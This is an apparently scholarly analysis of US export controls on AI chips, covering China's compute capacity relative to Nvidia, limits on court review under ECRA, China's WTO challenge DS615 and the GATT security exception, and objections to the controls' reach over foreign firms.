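Horinger is far smaller than the largest clusters, but if its chips ran as efficiently as H100s, it could finish a training run of 10^26 operations, a common regulatory threshold, in about 36 days. DeepSeek's experience suggests that the run would take longer. The controls have preserved a large American lead over Huawei, but they have not kept China below that threshold.

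### What would have happened without the controls

China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chip production had been developing for years before the AI boom. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* dates the national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 to 2017, and describes a newer state fund of about $138 billion for AI, chips and other technologies. Much of Huawei's growth would therefore have happened without the export controls.

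The controls probably helped Chinese chipmakers by giving them more customers. Caixin Global's *China's AI Chipmakers Are Turning Self-Reliance Into Sales* (2026) attributes the growth of Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads to both the controls and rapidly growing business demand for AI. Cambricon's revenue and profit more than doubled in a year. According to Epoch AI, this growth could reinforce itself, because Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, and Huawei's fixes make the chips more attractive. But Epoch AI also finds that these developers still use Nvidia's chips when they can get them, which suggests that many would never have switched without the controls.

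The extra chips that China makes because of the controls appear to replace less than a third of the computing power that the controls remove. If Chinese companies still bought a fifth of Nvidia's output, as they did in 2022, they would get 4.6 million H100e in 2026. Huawei will make 880,000 H100e. If the other four large Chinese chipmakers sell chips as powerful as Huawei's, the five together will make about 1.5 million H100e, about a third of what Chinese companies might have bought from Nvidia. The share replaced because of the controls is smaller, since Chinese companies would have made some of those chips anyway.

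The result could change by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100 chips that year. China might have bought a fifth of Nvidia's expected 2028 output, or about 20 million H100 equivalents, so Huawei alone could supply most of that amount two years later. However, this case assumes more memory production than some of the highest current forecasts, and Nvidia's output will keep growing after 2028.

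McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should remain because Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. The production figures support that claim about Huawei for the next few years. They do not rule out Huang's longer-term worry, since a chipmaker can stay behind Nvidia and still become good enough for most Chinese customers.

### Computing power and the models it produces

China has gained only about a tenth of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, yet its best models trail the best American ones by months rather than years. That gap is much smaller than the one in chip production, even considering that the comparison covers only released models.

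A developer needs far less computing power to train one good model than to serve it to hundreds of millions of people, so Chinese companies can put their best chips into training and accept having fewer for customers. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. A shortage of chips could explain part of that difference, but so could Chinese companies' lower prices and their practice of giving models away.

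Chinese developers have also learned to get by with fewer chips by doing more with each one, but this has not made Huawei's chips a full substitute for Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* mentions two methods: processing many users' requests together and splitting the stages of answering a request between machines. It also reports that DeepSeek still ran most of its work on Western hardware, and that using Huawei's chips had delayed its next model.

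Better algorithms weaken hardware limits meant to keep China below a fixed threshold, but they do much less to close the American lead. American companies can use the same methods on far more chips, so Colossus 2 would still have about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Chinese developers publish many of their models and methods, so American companies can adopt their improvements. American developers keep more of their methods secret, so Chinese companies can't rely on having the same access.

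## Challenges in American courts and at the World Trade Organization

A company or government that thinks a chip control is unlawful, or that BIS applies it unfairly, has few places to challenge it. In the United States, ECRA exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), China opened a case against the controls in 2022, but no panel has heard it.

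### What ECRA lets courts review

People who object to a federal agency's decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). That law requires agencies to ask for public comments before issuing most rules and lets judges overturn decisions that lack evidence or a reasonable explanation. ECRA exempts most of BIS's work from both provisions. BIS could therefore put the November 2026 rule into effect without asking for comments, and nobody can sue under the APA because BIS explained it badly.

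Penalties are an exception. Before BIS fines a company or suspends its right to export, it must offer a hearing, and the company can then appeal to a court that applies the usual APA standards. A company that BIS accuses of breaking a rule therefore has better access to a judge than one that only loses sales because of the rule. But accused companies usually settle, as Applied Materials and Cadence did, so judges rarely hear these cases.

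Everyone else can argue only that BIS exceeded the powers Congress gave it (an ultra vires claim) or that BIS or ECRA violated the Constitution.

Courts can still hear constitutional claims, because the Supreme Court held in Webster v. Doe (1988) that Congress must use very clear language to exclude them, and ECRA has none. But these claims are hard to win. A Chinese company might argue that BIS denied it due process by listing it without a hearing, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has held that a foreign organization with no property or presence in the United States has no due process rights. An American exporter might argue that ECRA gives BIS so much discretion that Congress has handed over its lawmaking power, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a law on that ground since 1935. The Export Clause argument against the H200 payment is more promising, because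 it relies on the Constitution's specific ban on export taxes.

### Changji Esquel's challenge to the Entity List

Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. In 2020 the Commerce Department put it and ten other Chinese companies on the Entity List, accusing it of using the forced labor of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The company denied this and sued, but in July 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused its request for a temporary order against the listing.

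The company argued as follows:

1. ECRA tells Commerce to list foreigners who threaten American security and foreign policy "pursuant to the policy" in one particular section.
2. That section covers weapons, terrorism, military programs and attacks on infrastructure.
3. Human rights appear only in a different section.
4. Commerce therefore has no power to list a company for violating human rights.

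In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd., et al. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), Judge Katsas wrote for the court that ECRA also lets Commerce take any other action necessary to carry out the law and not otherwise prohibited. Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's stated purposes, and nothing in it forbids listing companies for that reason. The company's lawyers had conceded that Commerce could probably create a separate list of human rights abusers.

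The company might have had a better chance under the APA, but an ultra vires claim has to meet a much stricter test. The challenger must show that:

- Congress has not expressly ruled out all judicial review;
- no other procedure for review exists;
- the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute.

The court quoted an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt that is unlikely to succeed. It also gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy and national security.

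BIS's own regulation requires "specific and articulable facts" to list a company, and Changji Esquel complained that BIS had given none. Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation, rather than a statute, could ever support an ultra vires claim. He added that, in any case, judges should not examine the facts, because that would restore the review that Congress had removed. In 2025, the Supreme Court endorsed a similarly strict test in Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas.

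Megaspeed would face the same obstacles if it sued over its listing, as would a data center company that challenged the November 2026 rule on rented computing power. Lawyers doubt that ECRA covers such rentals, but to win, the data center company would need to point to a clear prohibition, and ECRA does not appear to contain one.

Chinese companies can make more legal arguments against the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies, because ECRA's exemption does not apply to that list. The drone maker DJI argued that the Defense Department lacked evidence for listing it and had not adequately explained the decision. The D.C. Circuit upheld part of a lower court's ruling against DJI, reversed part and sent the case back.

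### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

An order to the AI company Anthropic shows how far the same statute can reach. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone. A second letter on June 26 exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on July 1.

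The apparent reason was that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) objected that Commerce had published no rule in advance and that other companies also offered models with advanced cyber abilities. Frazier wrote the day after the letter, too early to know whether those models had the same weakness. The complaint about notice is stronger, because Commerce had published no criteria and customers lost access without warning. But Anthropic could not have sued under the APA, and under the reasoning in Changji Esquel's case it would have needed to identify a specific prohibition that the letter violated.

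### When BIS decides not to enforce a rule

It is even harder to make BIS enforce a rule than to stop it from enforcing one. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals. The Court reasoned that agencies must choose which cases deserve their limited staff and money, and that judges are badly placed to second-guess those choices. It added that an agency that declines to act is generally not using its power against anyone.

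Suppose an American reseller turned down an order for Blackwell chips from the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company in late 2025, and a competitor took it. If the reseller asked a court to make BIS enforce the headquarters test, it would have three problems:

- ECRA rules out a suit under the APA.
- Even without ECRA, Heckler v. Chaney would lead a court to presume that it could not review BIS's choice.
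- The reseller might not have standing, the right to bring the case at all. In United States v. Texas (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more people under immigration law.

The reseller has lost money, which gives it a better claim to standing than the states had. It could also invoke an exception that the Court left open in Heckler v. Chaney, for an agency whose general policy is so extreme that it abandons its legal duties. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce any of the AI Diffusion Rule, but it promised a replacement and kept enforcing other chip controls, so a court would probably not call this abandonment.

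BIS's past leniency is more useful as a defense. In United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation (1973), the Supreme Court let a company accused of polluting a river argue that the government's reading of the law had misled it. A company that supplied chips for rental to Chinese customers could make the same argument about BIS's earlier advice on remote access. A seller that relied on the May 2025 announcement would have a weaker case, because a promise not to enforce a rule is different from advice that the conduct is legal.

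### Proving selective prosecution

A prosecuted exporter may complain that others did the same thing and were not charged. Two Supreme Court decisions make this claim very difficult to prove.

In Wayte v. United States (1985), a man who had refused to register for the military draft argued that the government was punishing him for protesting. Hundreds of thousands of people had not registered, but the government prosecuted only those who had reported themselves or whom others had reported. The Supreme Court ruled against him because he had not proved both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. To prove purpose, he had to show that officials chose the policy at least partly because it would mostly catch protesters, not just that they knew it would.

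In United States v. Armstrong (1996), Black defendants charged with crack cocaine offenses in Los Angeles sought the prosecutors' files to support a claim of selective prosecution. They showed that all 24 crack cases their lawyers' office had closed in 1991 involved Black defendants. The Court said that to get the files, they first needed some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of other races but had not.

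In the earlier example, two resellers each diverted 500 servers, and the government pursued only the one without political connections. To challenge this in court, the reseller it pursued would first have to find the other one and show that the government had comparable evidence against both. BIS keeps most of that information secret, and the reseller cannot demand it without already having some proof.

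The reseller would then have to show that officials singled it out for a forbidden reason, such as race, religion or political speech. A reseller that had publicly criticized the administration might have a claim, but one that merely lacked powerful friends probably would not. In Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture (2008), the Supreme Court used the example of a police officer who stops only some of the speeding drivers on a busy road. A driver who gets a ticket cannot claim unequal treatment just because other speeders did not get one. Favoritism could therefore breach Fuller's principle that officials must follow their published rules, yet still leave the less favored reseller without a defense.

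Unequal fines are also hard to contest. In Butz v. Glover Livestock Commission (1973), the Supreme Court held that a penalty within an agency's authority is not invalid merely because the agency was more lenient in other cases. Applied Materials could not have overturned its penalty just by showing that GlobalFoundries paid about one-seventieth as much per dollar of goods.

### Who could sue over the H200 payment

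A plaintiff can sue in federal court only if the defendant has caused it an injury that the court can remedy. Few of the people who object to the 25% payment have suffered such an injury.

| Possible plaintiff | Injury | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia or AMD | About $7,500 in tariff on a $30,000 chip | Needs the government's goodwill for future licenses |
| A chipmaker that refused to pay | Lost sales in China | Must show it was otherwise ready and able to sell |
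| A Chinese buyer | A higher price | Must show that the seller passed on the tariff |
| An Nvidia shareholder | Less valuable shares | The right to sue normally belongs to the company |
| A member of Congress | Lost control over taxes | Raines v. Byrd (1997) rules out most such suits |

An importer that paid the tariff has the clearest claim. It could sue for a refund in the Court of International Trade, which hears tariff cases. Small importers brought some of the cases that led the Supreme Court to reject the emergency tariffs in February 2026, and they were willing to sue because they had little to lose. But very few small companies pay the chip tariff, because it falls almost entirely on exports to China.

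If an importer did sue, it could rely on ECRA's ban on license fees. That ban is much closer to the clear and specific prohibition the D.C. Circuit looks for than anything Changji Esquel could cite.

### China's case at the WTO

China began its WTO case, DS615, on December 12, 2022, two months after the first chip rules, by asking the United States for consultations. Jaffe (2026) follows the case in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. The United States agreed to talk but replied that national security issues were "political matters not susceptible to review" at the WTO. Russia and Taiwan asked to join the talks. The United States accepted Taiwan's request and refused Russia's, citing the invasion of Ukraine. China expanded its complaint in February 2023, September 2023 and January 2025.

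If consultations don't settle a dispute within 60 days, the complaining country can request a panel to rule on it. China has been able to request one since early 2023, but Jaffe found that the dispute had not reached a panel. The US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending.

China's main claims come from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's basic treaty on goods. It cites these articles:

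- Article I, which requires a member to give every other member the best treatment it gives to anyone;
- Article XI, which forbids most bans and limits on exports;
- Article X, which requires members to publish trade rules promptly and administer them in a "uniform, impartial and reasonable" way.

China also makes claims under WTO agreements on investment, patents and services. It can challenge the rules themselves, so it doesn't have to point to a particular sale that BIS blocked.

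Article XI gives China its best claim. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had illegally restricted semiconductor exports, partly by taking up to three months to issue export licenses. A presumption of denial restricts exports far more than a delay does. In 2014 the United States itself, together with the European Union and Japan, won a case under Article XI against China's limits on rare earth exports.

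Article I has almost never been used to challenge security controls. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licensing discriminated against Eastern Europe. GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 under the treaty's national security exception, without addressing whether the licensing was discriminatory. The result of DS615 would probably depend on the same exception.

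### How panels have read the security exception

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but the action must fall into one of three categories. It may concern:

1. nuclear materials;
2. trade in weapons, or trade in other goods "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
3. a "time of war or other emergency in international relations".

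The United States argues that the words "it considers" leave the whole decision to the country taking the action. The first WTO panel to rule on the question rejected that view in 2019. Russia had blocked road and rail shipments from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan after seizing Crimea, and argued that the WTO could not review its reasons. The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, but it let Russia define its own security interests and judge what was necessary, as long as Russia acted in good faith and the measures had a plausible connection to those interests. Russia won because it was plainly in an armed conflict with Ukraine.

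Later panels took a similar approach:

| Ruling | Measure | Did the panel find an emergency? | Did the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2019 | Blocking goods in transit from Ukraine | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Making it hard for Qatari companies to enforce their rights in court | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Refusing to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari programs | Yes | No |
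| United States, 2022 | Tariffs on steel and aluminum | No | No |
| United States, 2022 | Requiring goods from Hong Kong to carry the label "China" | No | No |

In the Hong Kong case, the panel said an emergency meant a "breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations. Kim (2025) sets the standard higher, at war or a complete end to diplomatic and trade relations. The United States and China are rivals that trade heavily and hold regular summits, so the United States would probably meet neither standard.

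Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkey's Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global* (2023) reports that in December 2023 another panel accepted that the United States had imposed the same steel tariffs for national security reasons. This seems to conflict with the ruling on steel, but the panel was deciding whether the tariffs were "safeguards", a different kind of trade measure, so its ruling helps the United States less than it first appears to.

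### Whether AI chips fall under the exception

The United States would do better to argue that the controls keep goods from China's military. That argument falls under a category of Article XXI that does not require an emergency. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis note in *The National Security Exception at the WTO* that every WTO dispute over the article has depended on the category for emergencies, so the military category is untested.

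Liu and Lee argue that commercial and dual-use chips do not meet the criteria of Article XXI(b), which contains the exception's three categories. They are right that the exception cannot cover everything a modern army might find useful. Czechoslovakia made the same point in 1949 when it warned that almost any product could contribute to a country's "war potential".

But the text does not support excluding dual-use chips as a class. It covers weapons as well as "other goods and materials" traded to supply a military "directly or indirectly". Whether the exception applies depends on where the goods are going, so it could cover an H100 shipped to a Chinese weapons laboratory but not the same chip sold to a hospital.

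The American view has the opposite problem, because if each country could judge everything for itself, listing three categories in the treaty would serve no purpose. Panels have rejected that reading in every case in the table above.

The dispute is therefore likely to come down to how many of the chips would reach China's military. Jaffe draws on a test by the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, who would consider:

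- how likely the goods are to reach a military establishment;
- how sensitive and specialized their military uses are;
- whether there is military tension between the countries.

The United States has good evidence on the first point, since Reuters found in 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. It could also cite military-civil fusion and the difficulty of checking who uses a chip inside China. China could answer that most AI chips go to companies that use them for shopping sites, chatbots and cars, so a control on the whole country covers far more than military supply. Jaffe rates the American defense as between likely to succeed and a close call. The defense looks strongest for restrictions on buyers with military links and weakest for the presumption of denial that once covered every buyer in China.

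### Whether inconsistent enforcement weakens the defense

Smuggling should do little harm to the United States' defense at the WTO. Panels there ask whether a measure could plausibly protect security, and a law can do that even if some people break it. The government's decisions to relax the controls are more damaging, because they suggest it did not think the restrictions were essential.

China could cite the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which the United States traded for access to rare earths. The United States could reasonably answer that its weapons makers need rare earths, so it was exchanging one security benefit for another. The H200 licenses are harder to explain, because if the United States told a panel that these chips would supply China's military, China could point to the 25% payment and to the sales that BIS approved to Tencent despite the Pentagon's listing of the company.

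This would probably not defeat the whole defense. The United States could say it judged the risk from the H200 tolerable and the risk from Blackwells intolerable, and governments need to be able to loosen part of a control without losing the right to keep the rest. But the Russia panel warned members against relabeling trade interests as security interests. China already quotes ECRA's stated goal of keeping American technological leadership as evidence of an economic motive, and charging for access adds to that evidence.

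Uneven enforcement could matter more under Article X, which requires impartial administration. The Saudi panel tested each measure separately and excused one on security grounds but not another. A panel that did the same with the chip controls could accept the restrictions and still ask how explaining the headquarters test privately to Nvidia, but not to small resellers, served security.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

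Even a complete victory for China at the WTO might have no legal effect. A country that loses before a panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, and the panel's ruling does not become binding until the appeal ends. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States, which accuses it of exceeding its mandate, has blocked the appointment of new members. *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the hundredth block came on September 25, 2026. The losing side can therefore delay a binding ruling indefinitely by filing an appeal that cannot be heard, a practice known as "appealing into the void".

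The WTO's legal director counted 25 such appeals, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), though many countries choose not to appeal so that a ruling can take effect. The United States has already used this method against China in a case over American clean energy tax credits. The WTO published the panel report on January 30, 2026, and the United States appealed before members could adopt it. China expressed disappointment at the appeal to a body that does not function, according to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*.

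The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) describes the substitute appeals system that China, the European Union and other members set up in 2020. The system binds only the members that join, and the United States has not joined. A WTO ruling also would not help anyone in an American court, because the law that put the WTO agreements into effect does not let private parties sue over violations.

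If a ruling did become binding and the United States ignored it, the WTO could authorize China to restrict American trade in return. China has already done so without authorization, banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. A panel ruling would still give China a public finding that the American controls broke the rules. But it could also limit China's own controls on minerals, which may be one reason China has not asked for a panel.

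### Binding foreigners who had no say

A more basic objection is that the foreign direct product rule makes a Taiwanese factory selling to a Singaporean customer obey BIS, although neither company is American and neither country's voters elect the US Congress. *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), an essay by the law student Shivam Kumar on Völkerrechtsblog, complains that most countries have no formal say in how Washington classifies them, no right to an explanation and nowhere to appeal. The essay is about the country tiers in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, but its complaint applies equally to the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026.

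International law usually allows a country to regulate what happens on its own territory and what its own citizens do. A "protective principle" also lets it act against conduct abroad that threatens its security, such as counterfeiting its currency. The rule for AI chips fits this principle fairly well because it covers only chips above a set performance level. But the rule for some companies on the Entity List covers almost any product made with certain American technology. In 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling Huawei ordinary hard drives, which are difficult to see as a threat to American security.

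American courts are unlikely to narrow the rule. They prefer to read unclear statutes consistently with international law. But an ultra vires claim requires a clear prohibition, and Katsas found that similar interpretive aids could not supply one.

The best reply to the objection is that foreign chipmakers chose to use American technology, and its supplier may attach conditions. Any export ban affects foreign buyers who had no vote on it, yet few people think a country needs their consent to refuse to sell them something dangerous. On this view, the foreign direct product rule only stops buyers from using American tools to do what the United States would not do itself.

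That reply is weaker for a factory that bought its tools before the conditions existed. A chipmaker that installed American machines in 2015 could not have known that BIS would later restrict its customers, and replacing the machines would be impractical. The argument also depends on a real security reason for each condition, so it justifies keeping the most powerful chips from China's military much better than it justifies the November exemption for American-owned data centers.

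Kumar wants published criteria, a role for the affected countries and some form of review, but accepts that powerful states would still have the most influence over the criteria. The United States could provide part of this without a treaty. BIS could publish the evidence behind its choice of the five countries and say what each would have to do to get off the list.
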